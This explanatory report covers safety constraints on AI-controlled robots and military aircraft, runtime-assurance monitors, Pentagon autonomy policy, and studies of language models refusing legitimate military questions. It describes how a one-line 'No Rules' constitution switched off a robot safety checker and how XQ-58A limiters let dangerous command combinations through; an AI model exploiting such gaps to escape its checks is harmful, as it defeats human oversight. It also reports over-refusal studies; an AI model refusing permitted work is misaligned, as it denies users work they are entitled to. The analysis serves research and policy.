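A smaller experiment shows that whoever controls the constitution can make a model much worse at catching dangerous commands. Earlier researchers had tricked a model into giving a self-driving robot commands such as hitting a pedestrian. Sermanet and colleagues tested whether a second model could catch seven of these commands. With no constitution, it judged five correctly. When the prompt also told it to reason step by step and ignore claims that the scene was a simulation, it judged all seven correctly. With the same additions and a one-line constitution called "No Rules", it judged one correctly.

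The model did what the researchers had asked, since nothing violates an empty set of rules. Anyone who can edit the constitution can therefore switch the check off with a single line, so the paper proposes keeping the constitution in a protected "safety brain" between the main model and the robot's motors. The researchers did not build one.

Even with a protected constitution, a robot needs reliable information to apply its rules. If a robot without a camera receives an order to deliver a cake, it cannot use those rules to detect that the parcel on its back is a bomb. The language model that writes a phishing email without seeing the link has the same problem.

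*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) gives the example of an instruction to pour bleach onto an electronic device, which a separate safety layer can reject before the robot acts. Other hazards become apparent only as the robot moves. For these less obvious cases, the researchers used a video-generating model to simulate what the robot's policy would do in an altered scene.

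### Training a model to follow the rules it is given

A second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, tests whether models can apply a particular robot's limits. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave models a picture of several objects and a limit, such as a maximum load of 10 kg per arm. The models had to point to the objects the robot could safely handle. They pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

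The models were much better at recognising danger from a written description. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely type of injury in 92.3% of cases on average. But the best score for judging how an action would affect the danger was only 74%, and all the model families did worse with video than with text. These weaker results are more relevant to robots, which have to decide what to do based on what their cameras show.

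Jindal and colleagues then trained a Gemini robotics model on 200 more examples, with reasoning that went through the objects one by one. They used reinforcement learning to penalise the model for pointing to a forbidden object. Afterwards it broke the limits less often than any other model they tested. The new examples came from the same process as the test questions, which probably helped.

This training taught the model to apply whatever limit is in its instructions, rather than putting a 10 kg limit into the weights, so an operator can change 10 kg to 15 kg without retraining the model. The operator controls the rules, while the developer keeps control of how reliably the model follows them. This division is useful if the operator is trustworthy, but it gives no protection against an operator who is not.

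Google DeepMind's products combine both parts. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a model that reasons about safety before acting and calls on lower-level systems, such as collision avoidance, when needed. The robot models also inherit the general Gemini models' trained restrictions on harmful content. An operator can't edit these restrictions the way it can edit a constitution.

Google DeepMind released the next generation of its reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, in July 2026. The company called it its safest robotics model so far on ASIMOV-2.0, according to IT Brief UK. That ranks the model above its predecessors, but a buyer cannot tell from the ranking how often it still breaks a limit. Google DeepMind (2026) also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests how a model coordinates safety measures and deals with uncertainty during a task. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots,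 objects that such a test does not settle what a particular robot is authorised to do at a particular site.

Who can change a robot's trained models depends partly on who has access to them. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that developers can use the reasoning model through Google's AI Studio, while only early partners can get the models that move the robot. One of these runs on the robot and can adapt to a new two-armed body with fewer than 200 examples. Researchers could usefully test whether retraining on that scale also makes the model less likely to follow safety rules.

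### "Do not harm a human" in three jobs

A care robot, a police robot and a military robot could all start with the same rule, but each would need a different exception. The table gives one possible exception for each.

| | Care robot | Police robot | Military robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct the rule would block | Helping a patient through painful exercises after surgery | Knocking down a man who is stabbing someone | Firing at an enemy soldier |
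| Possible exception | The patient agrees and a clinician has prescribed the exercise | Force is necessary to prevent serious injury and an officer approves | A commander has approved an attack on a lawful target |
| What someone must recognise | Whether the pain is normal or a sign of injury | Who is attacking, and when he has stopped | Whether the person is a combatant, and whether he has surrendered |
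| Who could write it | The hospital | The police force, within the law on the use of force | The armed force, within the law of war |

In a constitution like AutoRT's, an operator could not create any of these exceptions by giving an order, because the rule on obedience ranks below the rule against injury. The operator would have to get the rule against injury rewritten, either by editing the prompt, which takes a minute, or by asking the supplier if the supplier controls it. Even the new wording may not be enough to make the robot use force, because the developer may have trained the model to refuse violence whatever its instructions are, and a force cap will still limit the robot.

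The "minimise harm" amendment would probably cover the care robot, and perhaps the police robot if the model could tell the attacker from the victim, but it would not cover the military robot. The law of war generally allows soldiers to attack enemy combatants who pose no immediate threat, such as a unit asleep in its barracks, but forbids attacks on those who have surrendered. A military exception therefore depends on the person's status, not only on how much harm the attack would prevent. Asimov's clause about inaction would fit a battlefield even less well, because it would oblige the robot to protect enemy soldiers too.

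Current models often misjudge pictures and video, so letting the model decide whether an exception applies would be risky. An operator could instead leave the rule unchanged and put the weapon on a separate circuit that only a person can activate. The exception would then be a permission in the deployment system, and an outsider could check who gave it and when. But a model with an unqualified rule against harm might still refuse to carry ammunition or lead soldiers into a building, so the operator would probably have to edit the rule anyway.

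### The makers' pledge

Some robot makers have tried to settle the question of military use by refusing to supply armed robots. In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree promised not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or the software that runs them, and not to help others do so.

They argued in an open letter that adding weapons to widely available robots that can reach places where people live and work raises "new risks of harm and serious ethical issues" (Fortune, 2022). Boston Dynamics' chief executive, Robert Playter, also had a commercial reason. He told Axios that people had been attaching makeshift weapons to robots they had bought, and that society would accept the technology only if the public could trust it.

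The pledge does not rule out working with armed forces. *Not Weaponizing Robots* (Liarokapis, 2022) notes that the companies did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves. Boston Dynamics still supported using its robots to inspect unexploded bombs and suspicious packages, according to Robotics and Automation News (2022). A bomb-disposal unit or an air force can therefore buy from a company that signed. For example, Nexithon Technologies' *The Air Force Bought a Dispatcher, Not a Humanoid* (2026) reports that the US Air Force awarded about $2 million in December 2026 for a project that will add Agility's humanoid, Digit, to a team of robots that inspect aircraft.

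The pledge restricts what the companies do but adds no safety constraint to the robot itself. A maker can refuse an order or stop providing support, which matters to a customer who needs spare parts and updates. The maker has much less power over someone who buys a robot through a reseller and mounts a gun on it.

### Humanoids for armed forces

Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco company started in 2024, has taken the opposite course by developing a humanoid called Phantom for factories and for war. Fox Business' *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China* reports that the Pentagon contract is for testing the robots, which Foundation designed to breach enemy sites and spare American lives. Eric Trump, a son of the US president, is an investor and the company's chief strategy adviser.

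The $24 million covers research contracts with the army, navy and air force rather than a bulk purchase of combat robots, according to 24 Канал's *США планують масово виробляти гуманоїдних роботів, які підуть попереду солдатів*. Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, said the company had deployed about ten robots in total. DonanımHaber's *Savaş alanında yeni dönem* reports that Foundation sent two to Ukraine in February 2026 for logistics and reconnaissance trials, and that Pathak said tests with weapons could begin in 2027. However, Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026) reports that experts dispute the company's statements about its contracts and battlefield deployments, and that federal records conflict with them.

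Pathak mainly argues that a humanoid could be more precise than a bomb. He told the reporter in Hindustan Times' *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers* that an army could send robots into a building to go directly to the target. He also argues that a country has to defend what it builds, and that China is working on similar machines. Punto Informatico's *Pentagono ordina i primi robot soldato per le missioni ad alto rischio* quotes a 2025 interview in which he said that the first robot to enter a building has to be lethal, because enemies will not show themselves to a docile one.

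The argument from precision is serious, since a bomb dropped on a target can also kill the family in the next room. But it works only if the robot or its operator can tell the family from the target, and in a dark building full of smoke that is harder than the tests that models failed in ASIMOV-2.0. Hindustan Times cites a Stanford University report that raises doubts about the reliability of highly autonomous military systems and about who would be accountable for their mistakes. The case for reconnaissance is stronger, because a robot that maps a building before soldiers enter can save lives without any exception to the rule against harm.

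Under Foundation's current plan, according to 24 Канал, the robot may handle movement, navigation and object recognition, but an operator has to confirm any use of a weapon. This keeps the most important exception, the decision to fire, out of the model. It also requires a working connection to the operator, which an enemy will try to jam. The army will then have to choose between a robot that can't fire and one that can fire without confirmation.

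## Fighter aircraft flown by AI

In September 2023, the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had AI agents fly a real jet in dogfights against a crewed F-16. In a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft, a pilot flies straight at an opponent and may pass within a few hundred metres. A distance limit like the ones used for robot arms would rule out much of this, as would training a model simply to keep away from other aircraft. The agents had learned some safety rules in training, but the jet also had a protective system and pilots on board, neither of which depended on the agents having learned them.

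### The X-62A dogfights

The jet was the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force modified to test experimental control software. DARPA's programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), began in simulators. Defense News (2024) reports that the agents won all five of their simulated fights against human pilots, but their developers had not yet trained them to follow safety guidelines, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the agents learned by trial and reward in billions of simulations, and that the developers added the aircraft's structural limits before live flights began. The five wins are therefore a poor guide to how well a safe agent fights, because a simulated F-16 flown beyond its structural limits can turn harder than a real one.

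DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the developers loaded their agents into the X-62A in early December 2022 and flew it several times over a few days. The official account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), counts 21 test flights in all, during which the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The dogfights against an F-16 took two weeks. The X-62A flew defensively at first, then attacked, and finally met the F-16 nose to nose. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 m) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (1,930 km/h).

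Accounts differ on what that speed measures. Defense News reports it as the speed of the jets, while Air & Space Forces Magazine says they flew at Mach 2, twice the speed of sound. It was more likely the speed at which they approached each other, since fighters slow down in hard turns and seldom dogfight far above the speed of sound. At that speed, they would have covered the last 610 m in 1.1 seconds.

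Citing national security, officials would not say how many fights the agents won (Breaking Defense, *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*, 2024). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the safety limits made the agents lose any fights.

### Training, safety trips and safety pilots

The X-62A had constraints in three places:

| Constraint | What it covered | Who could change it |
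|---|---|---|
| Training and software of the agents | Structural limits, combat training rules, the zones in which weapons may engage | The developers, sometimes within a day |
| The aircraft's "safety trips" | More than 200 limits on how the aircraft was flying | The Test Pilot School, which left them alone |
| Safety pilots on board | Anything the pilots noticed | The pilots, who could disengage the AI at any time |

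The safety trips date from the late 1990s, long before anyone planned to put a neural network in the jet. According to The Air Current, when the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that things still look bad for a moment after a trip and then slowly improve. He also said that all the flights had counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than ordinary flying in an F-16. The developers could replace an agent overnight without proving that the new one was safe, because the trips would work the same way whatever it did.

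The pilots never had to disengage an agent during the dogfights. This is good evidence that the agents flew acceptably, but only over a few flights against an opponent cooperating in a test. Kohler does not report how often the aircraft's automatic protection tripped, so it is harder to know how much the agents relied on it.

A smaller programme has published more about the weaknesses of such an arrangement. In July 2023 the Air Force flew the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft, with agents trained by reinforcement learning. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) analyses the aircraft's safeguards on the assumption that the AI "could do anything at any time". The developers had trained the agents to stay within limits. The aircraft also clipped each command to a permitted range and disabled the agent if speed or altitude went out of bounds. A remote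 pilot could disable the agent as well.

The analysis found gaps in the aircraft's safeguards and in what the remote pilot could see:

- The limiters checked each command separately, so they could pass a combination that was dangerous even though each part was allowed. They also kept no record of earlier commands. An agent could roll the aircraft left and right in ever wider swings without any single command breaking a limit.
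- The speed and altitude bounds were hard to change. Testers could not try out the automatic shut-off at a safe height with a temporary floor, and would have had to fly the aircraft to its real limits.
- The remote pilot's display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but that did not always mean that the agent was in control.

Bowers and Thomas called the safeguards effective but imperfect. With the design already fixed, the team could cover the gaps with extra test procedures, but these tended to be heavy-handed. One likely cause of the gaps is that separate programmes had developed the aircraft and the agents before anyone combined them.

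### Runtime assurance

Engineers call this general approach *runtime assurance*. It lets an aircraft use a controller that nobody has proved safe, such as a neural network, by adding two simpler parts. The standard version, the Simplex architecture, works as follows, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021):

1. The unverified controller flies the aircraft in normal conditions.
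2. A monitor watches the aircraft for an imminent breach of a safety limit.
3. When the monitor detects one, it switches control to a backup controller, which carries out a manoeuvre that engineers have verified.

The backup can be far less capable than the controller it replaces, because it only has to get the aircraft out of danger, not win a dogfight. The simple manoeuvre this requires is much easier to verify than a neural network. The monitor's task is harder, because it must switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. Altitude alone can't determine when to switch, since an aircraft 50 m above the ground is in no danger in level flight but can't be saved in a steep dive.

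The backup controller does not always have to be verified in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that checks made during operation can replace this verification. In one case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks avoided collisions even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

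On the X-62A, the last backup is a person in the cockpit who can take over. An uncrewed fighter has nobody aboard to do this, and an enemy may be jamming its link to the ground, so its automatic backup has to be good enough to work without human help.

A sudden switch can also spoil a legitimate manoeuvre. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler method on the X-62A in September 2024. Their software keeps predicting what would happen if the aircraft began its backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees, at that moment. The smallest safety margin along that predicted path is *h*. The software then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

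command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot + *λ* × backup, where *λ* = *e*^(−*βh*).

The constant *β* sets how late the backup starts to take over. When *h* is large, *λ* is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. When *βh* falls to 2, the backup has a 14% share of the command, and at *h* = 0 it has full control.

A human pilot flew all 14 test scenarios, over five flights, and was told to try to break the limits. The software kept the jet within its altitude limits and on the right side of a geofence every time. The forces on the pilot exceeded their limit of 4 g (four times normal gravity) by fractions of a g, because the aircraft's controls responded in a more complicated way than in the software's simplified model. Near the altitude floor the jet bounced gently, because the researchers had chosen to leave the pilot some control there. Singletary and colleagues say the method could also supervise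 an AI pilot. These flights did not test that, and they took place thousands of metres up, where an error of a few metres would not matter.

### Pulling up before the ground

The best-known runtime assurance system in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Flying a working aircraft into the ground has been the leading cause of death in F-16 accidents, often because hard turns made the pilot black out or lose orientation. Auto GCAS compares the jet's predicted path with the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control.

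The Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System to F-16s in 2014, and by the early 2020s it had saved about ten of them, according to public counts. These saves are stronger evidence that the system works than test flights are, because in each case a real aircraft was about to hit the ground. They also support the engineers' decision to rank staying out of the pilot's way above preventing every possible crash, since pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

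A simplified calculation shows how a system can protect a jet without interrupting much. Suppose the jet is diving at angle *γ* and pulls up at constant speed. The height it loses before it is level is

height lost = *V*²(1 − cos *γ*) / (*g*(*n* − 1)).

- *V* is the speed in metres per second.
- *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s².
- *n* is the strength of the pull-up in multiples of *g*. Gravity cancels about one of these, so *n* − 1 are left to bend the path upwards.

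At 250 m/s in a 30-degree dive, with a 5 g recovery, the jet loses 250² × 0.134 / (9.81 × 4) ≈ 213 m. If rolling level and starting the pull take another half second, it sinks a further 250 × sin 30° × 0.5 ≈ 63 m. The system therefore has to act at about 276 m above the ground, plus a margin for error. (The formula treats gravity as pulling squarely against the turn throughout. A more exact calculation gives 210 m instead of 213 m, so the simplification errs on the safe side.)

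| Dive angle | Lost in the pull-up | Lost in the delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level flight | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| 10° | 24 m | 22 m | 46 m |
| 30° | 213 m | 63 m | 276 m |
| 45° | 467 m | 88 m | 555 m |
| 90° | 1,593 m | 125 m | 1,718 m |

A fixed rule to pull up at 1,000 m would be easier to write and inspect, but it would interrupt a pilot safely flying level at 150 m to hide from radar. It would also act too late for a jet in a vertical dive, which would need to start pulling up more than 700 m higher. A fixed minimum altitude suits test flights, where nobody needs to fly low. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety study for a planned test of an AI wingman, ruled out hitting terrain by setting a minimum altitude.

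Bomb-disposal units and fire brigades needed someone to lift a limit that blocked their ordinary work. Low-flying pilots seldom need Auto GCAS disabled, because it accounts for the aircraft's speed and direction and acts only when a crash is close. But like a drone's geofence, it depends on its map, and it will not steer around a new mast missing from it.

### Aircraft from one company, software from another

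The Air Force is now buying uncrewed fighters, which it calls *collaborative combat aircraft* (CCA), to fly alongside crewed ones. It wants 500 combat-ready by 2032 and 1,000 eventually, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. General Atomics builds the YFQ-42A and Anduril the YFQ-44A, and both won production contracts in June 2026.

Each aircraft has flight software that keeps it stable and moves its control surfaces, and separate *mission software* that decides where to go and how to carry out an order. The two connect through a government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture. Taylor reports in *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* that in February 2026 General Atomics flew a YFQ-42A for more than four hours with mission software from another company, Collins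 Aerospace, while a person on the ground sent it mission-level commands. The YFQ-44A runs software from a third company, Shield AI. In a statement reposted in Instapundit's *SKYNET SMILES*, the Air Force says it separates flight and mission software so that it can move the best algorithms quickly between aircraft and avoid depending on a single supplier.

The split could also help safety. If the limits on speed, load and altitude stay in the flight software, the Air Force can replace the mission software without retesting those limits from the beginning, much as the ACE developers replaced their agents. But the XQ-58A's safeguards had gaps after separate teams built the aircraft and the agents, and a market in interchangeable software will make that division of work normal. Each new pairing needs tests of what the flight software lets through.

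The aircraft have progressed quickly from first flights to exercises:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | First YFQ-42A flights |
| February 2026 | YFQ-42A flies with Collins mission software |
| July 2026 | YFQ-44As fly in an exercise near crewed aircraft; ground crews practise loading them with inert missiles |
| September 2026 | General Atomics' aircraft, now the FQ-42A, flies with crewed Air Force fighters |
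| October 2026 | An F-22 pilot gives a YFQ-44A broad orders in flight, and its software works out the manoeuvres |

The July entry comes from *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (Military Embedded Systems, 2026), and the September entry from *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026). *Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue Collaborative Combat Aircraft Has Flown* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that a competitor has also flown. In the October test, the YFQ-44A performed simulated combat tasks.

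According to Breaking Defense, Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, told reporters in 2024 that there was no way to certify an aircraft flown by machine learning as fit to fly. Runtime assurance partly addresses this problem, because inspectors can concentrate on the monitor and the backup.

### Choosing what to attack

None of these flight limits helps an aircraft decide whether to shoot. A safety trip measures the aircraft's own speed, load and attitude, which don't depend on whether the aircraft ahead is an enemy bomber or an airliner. The ACE agents had rules about the zones in which they could use a weapon, but those rules concern whether a shot is possible and safe for other aircraft on the range, and a shot that meets both conditions can still hit the wrong target. The X-62A flights did not test target recognition either. *Training Environment for High Performance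 Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the aircraft does not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative adversaries.

The Pentagon deals with this decision in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The Directive defines an *autonomous* weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

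That phrase does not require a person to approve each shot, watch the weapon or be able to call it back. The government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning depends on the weapon, the target and the setting. A commander might, for example, send a CCA to destroy any fighter of a certain type inside a marked area for the next 20 minutes. The aircraft would pick its own targets, so it would be autonomous under the Directive. But the commander would still have used judgment about the place, the time and the kind of target, and the Directive could allow the mission if the weapon had passed its tests and reviews.

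The tests must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. If machine learning changes how the weapon behaves, the testing must start again. Lawyers must also review the weapon.

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some systems that defend bases and vehicles under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review if the military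 need is urgent.

The exemption matters for the CCA, which the Air Force describes as semi-autonomous. If a pilot in an F-22 selects each target, the CCA does not need the senior review. New mission software could let the same aircraft choose targets itself without changing how it looks from the outside. The Air Force would have to recognise that the update had made it an autonomous weapon and send it for review. The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is also disputed. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) states that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and argues for updating the definitions.

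In a June 2026 memorandum, the president ordered the defence secretary to revise the department's policy on autonomy in weapons within 90 days, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version, so the 2023 version remains the best public guide to the rules.

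In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine for choosing military targets. It describes a future move from systems in which a human starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and states that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries the same Bloomberg report in English, includes a Pentagon official's statement that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This statement is compatible with the doctrine because it describes current practice, not possible future systems. Outsiders will have trouble following the change because the latest public edition of the doctrine dates from 2018.

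## Language models that refuse legitimate military questions

An officer may want a language model's help in choosing a target, planning a raid or studying a terrorist group's methods, but developers train general-purpose models to be cautious about these subjects. In March 2026 EdgeRunner AI, an American company that builds language models for armed forces, published a test of how often this caution stops models from answering soldiers' legitimate questions.

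In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) put 221 questions to 31 public models and three of the company's own. US Army veterans wrote the questions without help from AI, and the main writer had 20 years in the Special Forces. The questions had to be realistic, fairly common among soldiers, and likely to be refused by current models.

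### How the scoring works

Each reply went into one of five categories:

- **Answer:** the model answered the question.
- **Refusal:** the model stated that it would not answer, for reasons of safety or policy.
- **Deflection:** the model did not refuse outright, but gave only generalities or changed the subject.
- **Lack of information:** the model declined because it did not have the knowledge, as when a question asks about "the carrier" without naming a ship.
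- **Blank:** nothing came back.

To score each reply, a program first searched it for about 60 words and phrases common in refusals, such as "I can't" and "danger". A reply with none of them counted as an answer. If the program found any, a second language model, the judge, read the reply and chose the category.

The researchers had tried using the judge alone, but it marked many full answers as refusals or deflections. The violent content usually triggered the judge's own safety training, the same problem the test was meant to measure, and the judge then misinterpreted its task. The word search also protected the test from these errors.

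Three different judges agreed on 98.6% to 99.4% of replies. That is reassuring, but they could all be wrong in the same way, and the researchers left a full comparison with human labels for later. The test also checked only whether the model gave an answer, not whether it was correct.

### From two-thirds answered to almost none

These are some of the results on the veterans' questions, in per cent:

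| Model | Answer | Refusal | Deflection | Blank | Lack of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| EdgeRunner Medium | 63.7 | 33.8 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 58.1 | 41.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 12.8 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4 | 54.6 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 16.6 | 83.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
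| MiniMax M2 | 8.7 | 69.7 | 21.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| EdgeRunner 20B | 3.0 | 96.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8 | 98.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With 221 questions, chance could move a rate near 50% by six or seven points either way, so the order of models with similar rates means little. The gap between DeepSeek R1, which answered about 147 questions, and GPT-5.2, which answered about nine, is far too large to be chance. An army that switched supplier could lose or gain most of its answers to the same questions. A setting can also make a large difference, since Grok 4.1 Fast answered more than three times as many questions with its reasoning mode off as with it on.

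The company's EdgeRunner 20B is a version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, trained further on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) reports that the model matched or beat GPT-5 on tests of military knowledge. But it answered only 3.0% of the veterans' questions, the same share as gpt-oss-20b, so the further training had not removed the original developer's refusals.

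EdgeRunner Medium, which the company built on a model from the French developer Mistral, did much better. However, the researchers did not test the original Mistral model, so the company's training may explain little of the difference.

FitzGerald and colleagues also removed most of the trained refusals from an open-weight model, which slightly reduced its performance on other military tasks. Such refusals therefore mainly restrict customers who don't have a copy of the weights.

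### What the blank answers suggest

Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned nothing for 12.8% of the questions (about 28). FitzGerald and colleagues attribute these empty responses to filters running outside the model. They kept the empty responses separate from refusals because such filters are much easier to change or remove than trained behaviour.

If the attribution is right, an army that had the filter removed could expect Sonnet to answer roughly 53% of all the questions instead of 46.6%. This estimate assumes that Sonnet would answer the blocked questions as often as it answered the 87.2% for which it returned something (46.6 / 87.2). Even if it answered every blocked question, the rate would reach only 59.4%. The other refusals and deflections would remain, and if they come from training, only retraining could remove them. GPT-5.2 returned no blanks, so removing a filter of this kind would not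 help its users.

The researchers write that the blanks are "presumably" due to filters, which is plausible but unproven, since a technical fault can also produce a blank. They reached Claude through Amazon's cloud service, so a filter could belong to Amazon or to Anthropic, and an army would need to know which company to ask. A filter can also return a polite standard refusal instead of a blank, which the test would count as the model's own.

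*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), a study of biology questions, suggests that this happens. It gave 19 models the same protein-design tasks with three kinds of target: harmless human proteins, proteins from dangerous microbes, and toxins or proteins from the most tightly controlled pathogens. Refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. Nearly all the refusals from Anthropic's models (99.8%) cited safety policy. The researchers interpret these as a few standard messages from the service through which users reach the model, not case-by-case decisions by the model. But a model trained to give a standard refusal could produce much the same replies, so a customer can't be sure from the replies alone whether to ask for a different filter or a different model.

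The distinction matters most for *edge deployment*, where the model runs on a device in the field instead of in a data centre. A model copied to a disconnected laptop keeps its trained refusals but loses any filter that ran in the supplier's cloud.

### Questions chosen because models refuse them

EdgeRunner has an obvious interest in these results. Defense One (2026) describes its models as able to run on a customer's premises with no internet connection, and quotes its chief executive, Tyler Saltsman, on the dangers that popular commercial models pose to the military. Saltsman also co-wrote the refusal study. The study concludes that armed forces need models trained for military work without the safety data that causes these refusals, but with other safety behaviour, such as avoiding harassment. This recommendation closely matches the company's business. The researchers published a poor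 score for their own model, which counts in their favour, but outsiders cannot repeat the main test because the veterans' questions are not public.

The company did release a synthetic set of 1,047 questions, and the models' refusal rates on it broadly follow those on the veterans' set. It is a poor measure of over-refusal, though, because some of the refusals may have been correct. FitzGerald and colleagues describe the questions as legitimate, but they generated them with a prompt for requests that a well-trained assistant should refuse, such as requests for classified details. A later step removed requests for illegal activities, but may have left other questions that a model should refuse.

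A bigger limitation is that the veterans' questions were picked for being refused, so GPT-5.2's refusal rate of 95% on them does not mean that it refuses 95% of what soldiers ask. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. One question is when an attack that is likely to kill 15 civilians may go ahead. The highest refusal rate was 1.7%, and most models refused nothing. DeepSeek R1, which refused about a quarter of the veterans' questions, refused 1.3% of these.

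This test was biased toward fewer refusals instead, because the researchers had screened the questions to avoid violence. Choosing the lawful option from a list is also less sensitive than explaining how to carry out an attack. Refusals were few, but two models refused questions about when a unit may fire, apparently because of words such as "engage" and "hostile intent".

*HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions in nine languages, shows that refusals can be rare when questions aren't chosen to provoke them. Gemini 3 Flash, which refused more than half of the veterans' questions, explicitly refused none of its 3,600 *HealMed* questions. The highest rate among the four models checked was 0.44%.

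How much refusals hurt a military unit therefore depends mainly on what the unit asks. If one in 100 of a supply office's questions resembled the veterans' and GPT-5.2 answered all the others, it would refuse about 1%, which the office would hardly notice. If half of an intelligence cell's questions were like the veterans', it would refuse about 48%. FitzGerald and colleagues say their questions are common, but they did not measure how common.

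The EdgeRunner test also contains no questions that a model ought to refuse, so a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. Weidener and colleagues included 15 plainly harmful biology requests and asked each five times. DeepSeek R1, the best public model on the veterans' questions, refused only 11 of the 75 attempts, while GPT-5.5 refused them all. A model can therefore have a high answer rate because it rarely refuses anything, even if it can't tell legitimate requests from harmful ones. Such a model might be good enough for some armies, because they could put their own checks around it.

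For routine questions, wrong answers may be a more serious problem than refusals, because an officer can see that a model has refused but may not notice that it has misstated the rules of engagement. The best models that Johns and colleagues tested got nearly one question in 20 wrong, and the weakest nearly one in five.

Developers have since replaced most of the models in the EdgeRunner study, and no later study seems to have put comparable military questions to their successors. Newer models do not always refuse less. Weidener and colleagues measured how well each model separated risky from harmless tasks by subtracting its refusal rate on harmless targets from its rate on the riskiest ones. Claude Opus 4.7 refused risky tasks no more reliably than earlier versions, and its difference was 65% smaller, apparently because the update made it refuse more harmless tasks.

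### Telling the model who is asking

FitzGerald and colleagues do not report telling the models that the questions came from soldiers. If the models were not told, the results show what a soldier gets from a model set up for the general public. An army would normally add a standing instruction saying who its users are and what they do, which might remove many of the refusals.

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, examined 2,390 legitimate requests that students had made while defending computer networks against professional attackers in a national competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, counting vague or watered-down help as refusal. They refused 21.8% of requests in which the student mentioned being authorised, for example by writing "I'm on the blue team" (the defenders), and 11.6% of the rest.

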